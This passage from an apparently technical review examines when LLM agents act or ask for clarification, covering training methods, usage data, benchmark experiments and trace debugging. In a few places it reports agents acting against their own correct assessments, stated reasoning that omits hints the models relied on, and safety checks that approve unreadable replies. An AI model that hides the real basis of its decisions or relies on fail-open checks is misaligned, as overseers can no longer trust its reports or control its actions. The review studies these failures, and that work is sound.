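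An LLM generated all the tasks, but three people reviewed 100 pairs, and each judged 94–98% of them well designed. Refusing and asking both count as correct, so the scores don't show whether an agent asked a useful question.

### When the answer arrives

An agent may ask a good question too late for the answer to help. Gulati and colleagues, whose study was discussed earlier, used 84 variants of tasks from three benchmarks, each lacking a goal, an input, a constraint or some background knowledge. They tested four models, one of them on only one benchmark. The agents couldn't ask questions. Instead, a user message supplied the missing information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the same model needed when it had the full request.

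The table shows how much the fact raised the success rate, in percentage points, compared with never receiving it. An agent succeeded if at least one of its three attempts did.

| Benchmark and missing information | Received at 10% | Received at 50% | Received at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use: goal | +38 | +4 | −1 |
| Tool use: input | +13 | +3 | −8 |
| Tool use: constraint | +5 | +1 | +1 |
| Tool use: background | +20 | 0 | 0 |
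| Coding: goal | +40 | +21 | +25 |
| Coding: input | +37 | +16 | +12 |
| Coding: constraint | +25 | +18 | +12 |
| Coding: background | +17 | −8 | +17 |

Early answers helped most in nearly every row. The constraint row for tool use is almost uninformative because agents rarely succeeded even with the full request. The background rows are based on only 5 and 12 combinations of task and model.

Gulati and colleagues conclude that an answer in the second half of a task leaves the agent worse off than no answer. Their coding results don't support this, since even an answer 90% of the way through a task helped with every type of missing information. A coding agent can often rewrite its patch near the end, while an agent in a short tool-use task may have nothing left to redo. Some of the coding tasks also took only one action, so all five answers arrived at the same point. On the third benchmark,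 which simulates office work, agents succeeded so rarely that timing made no clear difference.

In a separate test, three models had a tool for asking the user and each worked through 100 office sessions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, with its first question coming on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. In a short tool-use task, it would often be too late to correct a wrong goal around the midpoint. Instructing the model to confirm the goal before its first irreversible step takes little effort and addresses this problem directly.

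The researchers call GPT-5.2 an over-asker, but its 52% rate can't show that it asks too much, because every task in this test lacked some information and there were no matched complete tasks for comparison. GPT-5.2 did ask more questions than Claude (89 against 23) and succeed less often (3% against 11%), though the models differ in other ways too.

### Training a model to ask

Prompting leaves the threshold for asking where training set it, so some researchers train models to choose between acting and asking. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) does this with CIGAsk, a method that uses reinforcement learning. The model generates many replies, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. The tasks were questions about a table or text, some of them ambiguous, such as a question about a company's operating loss carryforward that doesn't say which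 of two years it refers to.

CIGAsk rewards correct answers and adds two further rewards. One teaches the model when to ask. It gives a bonus of 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query and a penalty of 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one. Answering a clear query directly earns no bonus beyond the reward for a correct answer. The other reward teaches it what to ask. If $y^*$ is the correct answer and $h$ the conversation including the user's reply, each question earns a reward in proportion to

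$$\log P_{\text{ref}}(y^*\mid h)-\log P_{\text{ref}}(y^*\mid h\text{ without the reply}),$$

where $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a fixed copy of the model. A question earns more if its answer makes the correct result more likely. In one case, an untrained model asked for "more context", learned nothing and gave a wrong total. The trained model asked which period the user meant and got the right figure.

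The results on financial questions, all with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, show both sides of the choice between acting and asking. The answer score measures how many words the answer shares with the correct one, and a perfect score is 1.

| Method | Asked on ambiguous queries | Asked on clear queries | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0% | 0% | 0.312 |
| Always ask first | 100% | 100% | 0.177 |
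| Prompted choice | 32.9% | 41.0% | 0.481 |
| CIGAsk | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

Prompting the model to choose between acting and asking is a form of self-check, and it did worse than chance at telling the two kinds of query apart. After training, the model did better than chance. When trained without the bonus for asking at the right time, it asked for clarification on only 17.1% of ambiguous queries. When trained without the reward for useful answers instead, it still asked on 76.3% of them, but its answer score fell to 0.744.

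A rate of 26% on clear queries may still be too high. Only about 16% of the queries in this dataset are ambiguous, so out of 100 queries, the trained model would ask for clarification on roughly 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones. More than half of its questions would be unnecessary. The model also learned with a simulated user who knew the true intent and always cooperated. In addition, the method needs every training query labeled as ambiguous or clear.

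Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, avoid such labels by measuring whether a question improves the result. From the same point in a task, they run the agent several times with a particular question asked first and several times without it. The value of question $z$ at history $h$ is

$$g(h,z)=Q(h,z)-V(h),$$

where $Q$ is the average result after asking and $V$ the average result when the agent carries on by itself. This resembles the value of information defined at the start, but it uses what the agent actually does with the answer instead of the best possible action.

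Training uses these comparisons to improve both the agent and a small controller that predicts the value of each question. With Qwen3-4B, the combination had the highest average score in all ten settings tested. On a travel-planning task, it scored 63.7%, against 50.5% for the next best method. On a test of whether the model asks about incomplete instructions and proceeds with complete ones, it scored 84.0% against 77.5%. Other gains were small. In telecom customer service, it scored 24.9% against 24.2%, a smaller difference than the two or three points by which scores varied between runs.

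A model trained with CIGAsk chooses between asking and answering as it generates text. The size of the bonus affects its threshold but doesn't appear in the output. If mistakes become more serious, the builder has to change the prompt or retrain the model, because there is no number to adjust. CLEAT is a partial exception because its controller asks a question only if the predicted value is above zero. If the controller doesn't ask, the model continues and can still ask its own questions. When Huang and colleagues removed the controller after training, the travel score fell only to 59.5%, so much of the improvement came from changes to the model itself.

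Training can also improve the questions a model asks without teaching it whether to ask. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to question a simulated user before a separate coding agent starts work. Removing information from bug reports had cut the agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. Training with rewards for asking about facts that matter, and that a user could plausibly know, let the small model match GPT-5's results with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. This setup suits a product that always interviews the user briefly before starting, where the user's effort depends on the number of questions.

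### How often deployed agents ask

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulated users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) instead examined how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%, according to Anthropic figures reported by the software company Cosmic.

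Claude also classified why it stopped. The most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), followed by gathering diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarifying a vague or incomplete request (13%), requesting credentials or access (12%) and getting approval before an action (11%). A self-check only for missing arguments would cover a fairly small share of these stops.

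Asking more on harder tasks is a good sign, but Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Product features such as Plan Mode may also affect how often it asks. Real sessions don't come in matched pairs, so the data can't show how often Claude should have asked. But users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and Claude could perhaps have asked for some of that first.

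In most cases, a coding agent decides without asking. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it, such as which files to change. Each prompt led to around 10 actions on average, so asking before every uncertain step would interrupt users too often, and a wrong choice of file is usually easy to undo. These conditions favor a low threshold for acting, but they don't apply to an agent that sends payments or emails.

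## Retries, a prompted choice and an explicit rule on the same tasks

Sun's *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems*, from April 2026, compares a retry loop, a self-check and an explicit rule on the same tasks. Sun divides control into three parts. A *signal* is a recorded estimate, such as the sufficiency score. The *rule* uses the signals to choose an action. *Execution* carries out the action, for example by writing the calendar event or wording the question. Sun argues that when each part leaves its own record, a builder can trace a failure to one part and fix it without changing the others. In a self-check, one model call makes the estimate, picks the action and usually words the question, so a bad result could come from any of these steps.

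The explicit rule matched or beat the other versions in almost every comparison in Sun's three experiments, but some of its lead came from other differences between the versions.

### Booking a meeting

The request to meet Jack at 11:30 is one of eight in the calendar experiment. Sun left zero to four of the required fields out of each request, and three requests also had a vague reference in place of a field, such as "Jack's usual slot". A simulated user had all the facts but gave only the ones the agent asked for. The agent had six turns, each either a question or a booking attempt, and it succeeded only if all four fields matched the user's facts. Sun ran each request ten times with Granite 4 micro, a compact model from IBM.

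Under the explicit rule described earlier, the code first checks whether the last action was a failed booking. If it was, the agent must ask. Otherwise, the agent books if the sufficiency score is 1.0 and asks if it is lower. This order protects against a wrong score. If the model wrongly marks the date as present, a rule based on the score alone could keep trying to book the same bad event until the turns run out.

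The table shows how often each version succeeded and the average number of turns that the last two used.

| "Schedule a meeting..." | Retry loop | Self-check | Explicit rule | Turns, self-check | Turns, explicit rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "with Jack on 2026-02-17 at 11:30 for 30 minutes" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| "with Jack on 2026-02-17 at 11:30" | 0% | 100% | 100% | 2.9 | 2.2 |
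| "with Jack on Jack's usual slot at 11:30" | 0% | 100% | 100% | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| "with Jack at 11:30" | 0% | 100% | 100% | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| "with Jack at Jack's usual time" | 0% | 50% | 100% | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| "with Jack" | 0% | 60% | 100% | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| "with the usual team" | 0% | 60% | 100% | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| (no details) | 0% | 10% | 100% | 6.0 | 2.5 |

The retry loop's zeros on incomplete requests resulted from the design, because the loop had no way to ask for the missing information and its prompt forbade guessing.

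The limit of six turns probably explains much of the self-check's decline. With two fields missing, the agent used 4.9 turns on average, of which 1.9 were failed bookings and one was the successful booking, which leaves two questions, one for each missing field. It seems to have booked too early, asked about one field, booked too early again, asked about the other field and then succeeded. With three fields missing, the same pattern would take seven turns, one more than the limit, and with four it would take nine. Under the explicit rule, the agent asked about all the missing fields at once, so it usually needed only one question and one booking. With the same instruction, or with ten turns, the self-check would probably have scored much higher, though the early bookings would still have been mistakes.

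With the same prompt, Llama 3 8B, an open model from 2024, made the opposite mistake and asked too many questions. It used between 5.5 and 6 turns on every request, mostly on questions, and failed in three of ten runs even when the request was complete. This fits the earlier evidence that the threshold for asking varies widely between models. With the explicit rule, Llama succeeded in every run on six of the eight requests.

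### Tracing a failure to one part

The explicit rule did worst with Llama when only the duration was missing, succeeding in five of ten runs, one fewer than the self-check. In Sun's trace of this failure, the score was 0.75 and the list of missing fields contained only the duration. Both were correct, but the question was about the date and time. The signal and the rule had worked, so the fault was in the call that worded the question. Sun changed only that call's prompt, to forbid questions about any other field, and the agent then succeeded in all ten runs.

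The rerun is stronger evidence than the trace, because the part with the visible mistake isn't always the best one to fix. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) studied an image-captioning system in which one component listed the things in a picture, a second wrote possible captions and a third chose the best. They had people correct one component's output at a time, then ran the rest of the system on the corrected output. Fixing the third component helped more than fixing the first (27% against 18%), although the designers had expected the biggest gain from the first. In one case, removing a wrong word from the first component's list made the caption worse. The list then described a teddy bear wearing glasses, and the second component gave that combination such a low probability that it wrote about a person instead.

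Some failures also involve more than one part. When the user asked for a meeting with "the usual team", Llama marked the attendees field as present although the user had named nobody. The call that wrote the event then listed "the usual team" as an attendee, and the booking failed. The rule then made the agent ask for confirmation, but the user's "Yes" supplied no names. Sun attributes this failure to both the signal and the execution. The program probably also made it worse by treating a field as confirmed for the rest of the run once the model has marked it present.

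The rule also depended on a good validator here. "The usual team" has the right form for an attendee, so a validator that checked only the form would have accepted the event, and the agent would not have asked.

### Finding one person among 200

In the second experiment, the agent searched a made-up organization of 200 people for one person who matched a partial description. Each person had a department, role, location, project and level. The agent could ask for a missing attribute, visit someone who fit the description, or reject that person and try another.

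The explicit version used two signals, which code calculated without a model. If $n$ people fit the description, the sufficiency signal is $1/n$. The correctness signal estimates whether the person just visited is the right one. For each attribute the user hasn't given, the code finds the share of the other candidates who match the visited person, then averages these shares. If level is the only unknown attribute and a quarter of the others share the visited person's level, the signal is 0.25. The correctness signal is lower for people who resemble someone the agent has already rejected.

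Under the rule, the agent asks for attributes until at most two candidates remain or only one attribute is unknown, and then visits a candidate. It accepts the candidate if the correctness signal is at least 0.5. If the signal is lower, it visits another candidate when few remain and usually asks for another attribute when many do.

Sun also tested a second self-check, with advice about the decision added to its prompt. Each version had 20 runs per scenario.

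| Scenario | Retry loop | Self-check | Self-check with advice | Explicit rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person fits | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 13 people fit | 45% | 85% | 95% | 100% |
| Two fit, and the first visit is to the wrong one | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ten fit, and the first visit is to a wrong one | 65% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 fit, and the first visit is to a wrong one | 60% | 35% | 35% | 100% |

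Sun presents the version with advice as a test of whether a model can carry out the same policy from a prompt, but the model never had the rule that the code followed. The advice was only that asking first is usually safer when many people fit, and that after a wrong visit the model could ask or try someone else. It left out the cutoffs and the correctness signal.

In the last scenario, by Sun's account, the explicit version first asked for the location, which left five candidates, and then visited the wrong person. Only one other candidate shared that person's level, so the code ruled out both, leaving three. Sun blames the prompted versions' failures on this update but gives conflicting accounts of whether they saw it. Sun writes in the main text that the updated state wasn't available to the model when it decided, but in an appendix that both prompted versions saw the new count on the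 next turn, after they had committed to an action. The description of the setup also lists the number of untried candidates among the facts every version received.

The averages suggest a simpler explanation, that the retry loop and both prompted versions mostly went through the candidates one at a time. The prompted versions asked only 0.05 and 0.2 questions per run, so they hardly ever narrowed the field to five people. They made about four wrong visits per run, and the retry loop made 3.5. After the forced wrong visit, four random visits among the other 11 people would find the right one 36% of the time, and each prompted version succeeded in 7 of 20 runs (35%). The retry loop succeeded in 12 of 20, but the difference could be due to chance. It's unclear why the prompted models asked 1.5 to 2 questions when 13 people fit the description but almost none when 12 did.

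The explicit version's results don't fit Sun's account either. It averaged two questions and no rejections per run in this scenario, but the run Sun describes had one question and two rejections. The right person in that run was the only candidate at level L3, so the published formula should have produced the lowest possible correctness signal, 0.05, but Sun's trace shows 0.95. The 100% success rate may be real, but it is unclear how the explicit version achieved it. Since code calculated both signals, this experiment mainly compares a hand-written search program with a language model.

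### Deciding when to stop searching

The third experiment is the fairest comparison, because a self-check and one version with an explicit rule used the same model, passages and actions. The agent had to decide whether it had enough passages to answer a question. It started with three passages from a collection of 2,000 and could stop or expand the search, first to six passages and then to nine. Sun counted a run as a success if the final set contained the text of the correct answer.

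The 150 questions came from Natural Questions, a standard set of real search queries. For the 50 easy questions, the passage with the answer was among the first three. For the 50 medium ones, it appeared only after one or two expansions, and for the 50 hard ones it never appeared.

The self-check chose whether to stop or expand in one call and gave a reason. The three explicit versions stopped when a score reached 0.8, but each calculated the score differently. One asked the model whether the passages contained the answer and how confident it was. Another measured how similar the passages were in meaning to the question, and the third combined the two. The table shows the success rate, with the average number of expansions in brackets.

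| Version | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-check | 100% (0.10) | 14% (0.08) | 14% (0.14) |
| Rule with the model's judgment | 100% (0.62) | 88% (1.34) | 18% (1.66) |
| Rule with similarity | 100% (1.12) | 90% (1.66) | 18% (1.84) |
| Rule with the combined score | 100% (0.84) | 94% (1.62) | 18% (1.84) |

Sun reports inconsistent results for the medium questions. In the text, the success rate is 12% for the self-check and 86% for the score that combines the rule with the model's judgment. A later table gives 88% for the combined score with the same settings. Sun's failure counts, 44 for the self-check and 3 for the combined score, correspond to success rates of 12% and 94%. The gap between the two methods is large whichever figures are correct.

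In 28 of the self-check's 44 failures on medium questions, the model wrote that the passages didn't contain the answer and still chose to stop. For example, when asked where Iowa State's football coach came from, it gave "Passages do not explicitly contain the answer" as its reason for stopping. In another 13 failures, it took a wrong answer from an irrelevant passage.

The 28 failures are the paper's best evidence against self-checks, because the model's assessment was right and only the action was wrong. But the self-check almost never expanded the search, even on easy questions, so the model may have misunderstood the options, for instance by taking "stop" to be the right choice when it had no answer. If it wrote the action before the reason, the reason couldn't have influenced the action. Defining the two options more clearly might have prevented some of these failures.

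The measure of success also favors searching more. Because of how Sun defined the groups, a program that always fetched nine passages would score 100% on the easy and medium questions. The explicit versions came close to that with fewer expansions, which is useful but less impressive than the jump from 14% to 88% suggests. They also expanded the search on many easy questions, where they already had the answer. *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (2026) describes how extra searches take time and compute, and how the added text can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Sun's measure can't detect such a change because the agent never has to write an answer.

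Sun used the recorded scores to test other cutoffs for the combined score without calling the model again. Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.9 increased success on medium questions from 78% to 92%, but it also increased the average number of search expansions per easy question from 0.66 to 1.16. A builder can use such results to weigh missed answers against wasted searches. Sun could replay the decisions this way because the passages for every round had been stored. This wouldn't work if the agent's actions changed a calendar or a user's replies, because the old records wouldn't contain the results of different actions.

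The records also show that, with the combined score, 40 of the 41 failures on hard questions came after the agent had expanded the search as far as it could. Fixing these failures requires a better search tool, because a better score or cutoff could not have made the agent search any further.

### Other differences between the versions

In the calendar experiment, the self-check had only a minimal prompt, while the explicit version had several advantages besides its rule:

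- A separate call went through the required fields one by one.
- The program remembered which fields the user had confirmed.
- The agent asked about all the missing fields together.
- The agent could not book again immediately after a failed booking.

A builder could add most of these to a self-check. The prompt could require a field-by-field check and a single question, and code could keep the list of confirmed fields and include it in each call. Sun points out that a model might ignore an instruction not to book twice in a row. Code could block the second booking, but that would be an explicit rule for one case.

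The self-check also used a higher temperature to make its choice (0.5) than the explicit version used to mark the fields (0.1), so the explicit version's assessments varied less between runs.

The explicit version used two model calls per turn but fewer calls in total on most incomplete requests. For the meeting with Jack at 11:30, it averaged about four calls. The self-check averaged about eight, and needed a second call whenever the model chose to book.

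To measure the effect of the explicit rule alone, an experiment would have to give both versions the same checklist, memory and temperature, and vary only whether the model or code picks the action. The search experiment comes closest, but its explicit version used a different question and required a score of 0.8 before stopping, which favors searching. A useful test would keep the self-check's single call but have code expand the search whenever the model's output marks the answer as missing. This would show whether the separate call is necessary or whether having code act on the assessment is enough.

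### Whether stronger models close the gap

Sun expects stronger models and better prompts to narrow some of the gaps in success, but the experiments can't test this because both models, Granite 4 micro and Llama 3 8B, are small. Other studies have tested a wider range of models for correct assessments followed by wrong actions.

The pattern is common in small models. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. It counted a tool as necessary for a problem if the model failed at least once in ten attempts without it. Llama 3.1 8B left the calculator unused on 74% of the arithmetic problems where it needed one, and used it on 14% of those where it didn't. The researchers could often predict from the model's internal activity whether it needed a tool, and most of the errors arose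 because the model's action didn't match that internal signal.

Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, found a similar internal signal for impossible math and code problems in models with up to 70 billion parameters. Artificially strengthening or weakening the signal made the models more or less likely to recognize in their answers that a problem was impossible. This suggests that the models can use the signal, which being able to read it would not prove on its own.

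Larger models from 2023 to 2025 also failed to act on ambiguity they recognized. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most recognized 60–80% of ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, but when simply asked to answer, even the models most willing to seek clarification did so for only about 5% of them. Many of the models also judged clear questions to be ambiguous, so their recognition was weaker than the 60–80% figure suggests.

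Reasoning helps with some of these errors. In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) had 18 models state which tools a task needed and, separately, carry out the task. On tasks where every step needed a tool, Qwen3-235B judged correctly but acted wrongly in 43.87% of cases without reasoning and in 4.31% with it. But on tasks that needed no tools, GPT-5.5, a reasoning model, correctly judged that it needed none but called one anyway in 45.48% of cases. On mixed tasks, it judged correctly but made the wrong calls in 57.34% of cases. It still completed about 85% of both kinds of task, so many of these calls probably did little harm beyond wasting time.

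*STOCKTAKE*, a benchmark by Deb and Krishnan (2026), provides stronger evidence about recent models because wrong actions cost money. A model manages an importer's stock for 26 weeks and is not told directly about problems such as port congestion or a failing supplier. Each order must include a written rationale, so the model assesses the situation and acts in the same call, as in a self-check. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 named 84–88% of the problems, usually in the week they began.

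Their costs differed much more. On a scale where 0 is a fixed reordering rule that ignores all warning signs and 1 is a program that tracks the probability of each problem, GPT-5.4 scored 0.62, Claude 0.49, Grok −0.13 and DeepSeek −0.23. In one run, Claude correctly identified a blocked port but counted the 104 units in transit as available stock, and ordered nothing even though its shelves had been empty for two weeks. DeepSeek tended to overreact. After correctly diagnosing a canal closure that lasted only two weeks, it paid for air freight and ordered far more than it could sell.

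Deb and Krishnan also found that during long disruptions, 34–43% of the weeks with a correct diagnosis ended in a shortage. The overall costs are better evidence of a failure to act than this figure, which is weak evidence because the models noticed severe problems more often than mild ones, and severe problems cause more shortages.

A separate rule wouldn't easily fix these mistakes, because moving a decision into code helps only if someone can write a good rule for it. In Sun's calendar task, the right action follows directly from the assessment, since an agent that finds the date missing should ask for it. But knowing that a port is congested isn't enough to decide how much to order. The program at the top of the scale chose its orders by simulating about 200 possible futures, using the true probabilities of each problem, which the models didn't have.

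Studies of when agents ask questions also suggest that general progress won't be enough. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* that research agents, including one built on GPT-5.4, usually state an assumption and carry on when they notice a gap in a request. Liu and colleagues found that the ability to hold back was largely independent of skill at the tasks.

### Whether the explicit version is easier to inspect

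Sun's second argument doesn't depend on how strong the model is. A self-check combines the assessment and the choice in one call, so a builder can't examine or replace either one separately. This is true of the design, but the experiments show less about how much it matters in practice. The best evidence is the Llama failure that Sun traced to the question prompt and repaired, along with the replayed search scores.

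A self-check can also be partly inspected. Sun found the 28 contradictory search decisions by reading the reasons the prompted model had written. Those reasons were visible in the trace, but no code acted on them. With an explicit score, code can compare 0.75 with 1.0 and prevent a booking. But an explicit record contains only the signals its builder chose. For "the usual team", it showed that the model had marked the attendees as present, but not why.

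Sun didn't measure how quickly or accurately people find faults in each design, so we don't know how much the designs differ in ease of inspection, even for these small tasks.

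## Finding out why an agent acted or asked

Suppose a calendar agent has an instruction to ask about anything missing. A user writes "Schedule a meeting with Jack at 11:30", and the agent books it for tomorrow without asking. There are at least five possible explanations:

- The prompt lacked something the model needed. For example, the program might have shortened a long conversation and cut the instruction to ask.
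- The model wrongly judged that it knew the date.
- The model noticed that the date was missing but booked the meeting anyway.
- The model asked, but the parser misread its reply.
- The parser read the reply correctly, but the program ignored it.

Each explanation calls for a different fix, and a better prompt won't repair a parser.

### What a trace can separate

The table shows what a builder can learn from a trace that stores the full prompt, the model's raw reply, the parsed result and the action that followed.

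| Explanation | Retry loop | Self-check |
|---|---|---|
| Something missing from the prompt | Visible in the stored prompt | Visible in the stored prompt |
| Wrong judgment | Not visible, because the model writes no judgment | Visible if the output lists the missing facts |
| Right judgment, not followed | Not visible, for the same reason | Visible if the output lists the missing facts |
| Parsing fault | Visible from the raw reply and the parsed result | Visible from the raw reply and the parsed result |
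| Program ignored the result | Visible from the validator's result and the next action | Visible from the model's choice and the next action |

If a self-check outputs only "book" or "ask", the trace doesn't show whether the model misjudged the request or identified the missing date and booked anyway. A list of missing facts helps distinguish the two. An empty list suggests a wrong judgment, while a list that includes the date suggests that the model booked despite identifying the gap. Sun could count the searches that stopped despite a missing answer only because the model had written down its reasons.

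Many traces contain less than this. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tested which parts of a trace a reader needs to find where a failure began. In its simulated workflows, one component chose a valid but wrong reference to a record, and nothing visibly went wrong until a later step used it. Five models read the traces and tried to name the step where the fault began. With the full trace, they named the right step in 33.8% to 97.2% of cases, depending on the model. With only basic fields, such as step types, tool names and statuses, they still detected almost every failure but named the right step in at most 0.5% of cases.

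Accuracy fell to zero for every model when the researchers removed only the content of the components' decisions. The test's design partly explains this result, because removing that content made pairs of traces with different origins identical. But a real trace has the same problem if it records that a booking succeeded but omits the reply that led to it.

### Choices lost between the model and the action

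A parsing fault can look like a bad decision by the model. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, examined 469 runs in which commercial models answered without calling any tool. In 462 of them, the model had written a tool call and a final answer in the same text reply. The parser gave priority to the final answer, so the program never made the call, and the user received the result the model had predicted. The model shouldn't have written an answer before the tool ran, but the program made the mistake worse by discarding the call. The format also affected how often Qwen2.5-14B called tools, which it did in 61% of runs with this text format and 93.5% with its built-in format for tool calls.

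Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how programs handle model replies more generally in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*. They examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agents call a model and act on the reply. For each one, an LLM agent described the job the call had to do. A second agent, which never saw the code, used this description to derive an *expected contract*, the conditions the program should enforce before the call, in the prompt and after the reply. A third agent extracted the conditions the code did enforce. People reviewed the work, making 17,428 judgments.

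The model's replies contained 917 outputs, and 48% of them could determine what the program did next or run as code. No person saw 73% of those outputs before the program used them. The programs never verified 67% of the constraints they applied at the prompt stage. For example, one trading agent's prompt specifies at most eight indicators with exact names, but its code checks only that the reply contains a tool call. An instruction to ask about missing facts is likewise only a request unless code checks the result.

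Code checked something both before and after the call in 82% of the places, but only 5.3% met their whole expected contract. That share is low partly because a place had to meet every condition to count. A typical job had four conditions, and the programs fully met 37% of the individual conditions. Other analysts might expect somewhat different conditions. Still, the gap shows that a builder can't judge a program's safety by counting its checks, since many test only whether a reply has the right form.

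Some checks treat an unreadable verdict as approval. One optional safety check uses a model to judge whether a proposed action follows a policy. Five of its six possible outcomes allow the action, including an empty reply, a reply that doesn't parse and a failed request to the model. Another program blocks a topic only if the reply starts with "No", so a lowercase "no" approves it. In 30 of the 40 agents, Weng and colleagues found a total of 146 gaps where the code used a default or carried on when it should have rejected an invalid reply.

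An act-or-ask choice can fail the same way if the code books the meeting whenever it can't read the `action` field. Stopping or asking is a safer default. The trace should also record that the program used a default, or that default will look like the model's choice.

### Why a stated reason is weak evidence

Suppose the model wrote "This user usually books for the next day" before it booked the meeting. That could be why it made the booking, but a model can write a plausible reason that leaves out what changed its answer.

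Researchers often test this by putting a hint in the prompt and checking whether the model mentions it after relying on it. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), earlier work found that reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning mention such hints less than 20% of the time. Models also omit factors other than planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) checks explanations by changing the prompt and observing whether the behavior changes. It describes cases where the written reasoning left out important parts of the decision, although it doesn't estimate how common they are.

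But written reasoning can affect what a model does. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a log file was locked. Moving the file broke a rule if it was locked and helped with the task if it wasn't. The researchers had two Qwen models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, reason about each prompt, then swapped the reasoning between the two prompts in a pair. The models' actions followed the reasoning they were given, even when it contradicted the prompt.

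These results are compatible because the text a model writes can influence its action without revealing why the model wrote it. In the meeting example, the sentence about the user's habits may have led to the booking, while something else in the prompt may have led the model to write it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* found that how much the reasoning matters also depends on the difficulty of the task.

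It is hard even to measure how often agents act differently from what they say. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that agents generally carried out the decisions they stated but often drew the wrong conclusion from their own reasoning. The measured rate of mismatch between stated and actual decisions varied about tenfold, depending on whether the researchers guessed the stated decision from phrases in the text or had the agent mark it with a tag. Builders who want to compare stated decisions with actions should therefore have the agent record its decision in a separate field.

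A model's stated reason is most useful as a hypothesis. *Position* (2026), a paper on making models more self-consistent, describes a test that changes the factor given as decisive. If the stated reason is the user's habit of booking for the next day, the builder can remove the old bookings from the prompt and rerun the model. If it still books for the next day just as often, the habit probably wasn't the reason.

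### What a successful run can hide

Builders often choose failed runs to investigate, but successful runs can contain the same mistakes. Suppose a retry loop allows three attempts, each with an independent 70% chance of passing. Then 97.3% of runs pass ($1-0.3^3$), and the success rate doesn't show that 30% of first attempts failed. The passes also include any run where the model replaced a null with a guess to satisfy the validator.

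*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) shows that retries can completely hide failures. Pakhomov and Nijkamp ran a scripted agent, with no model, in a simulation where tool calls failed at random and the agent retried them. They saved the simulation at 24 points and continued it five times from each. When a fifth of calls were set to fail, runs from the same point differed at 22 of the 24 points but always received the same final grade.

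Sometimes a run succeeds by luck. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that had to count the characters in two files and set a ticket's priority accordingly. The agent ran the counting command on the folder's name, so it never got the counts. It then set the priority to 2, which happened to be correct.

To find such cases, a builder can record how often the first attempt passes, how many attempts each run takes, and whether any field changes from null to a value during a retry. This record can be incomplete because, as Verma found, a formatting fault may hide other errors. Reporting success separately for complete and underspecified requests also helps.

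### Replaying the decision

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who blames a failure on something in an agent's history should test the claim by experiment. The test restores the state just before the decision, changes only the suspected cause and lets the agent continue. For a single act-or-ask choice, the procedure is:

1. Save the exact request that led to the booking, including the instructions, tool definitions, conversation, model version and settings.
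2. Send it again unchanged 20 times and count how often the model asks. Intercept the tool calls so that the agent doesn't book 20 meetings.
3. Change one element and send the new version 20 times.
4. Compare the two asking rates.

Suppose the model asks a question in 14 of the 20 unchanged reruns, which is 70%. With so few reruns, the true rate could be quite different. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, is

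$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of reruns and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With $\hat p=0.7$ and $n=20$, it runs from about 48% to 85%. With 140 questions in 200 reruns, it would narrow to about 63% to 76%.

Now suppose the saved conversation includes a list of Jack's free times tomorrow, and the builder suspects that the list made the model more likely to book for that day. When the builder removes the list, the model asks in all 20 reruns. The asking rate rises by 30 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 8 to 52 points, so the list probably contributed. If the model had asked in only 17 of the 20 reruns, the interval would run from −11 to 39 points, and the builder would need more reruns to tell whether the list mattered.

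Removing the list also shortens the prompt, which could itself affect the result. To rule this out, the builder can replace the list with irrelevant text of the same length. The source of a statement can matter as well as its content. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which models corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 points more often when the same words came from a user, a tool or a memory than when they came from the model's own earlier reasoning.

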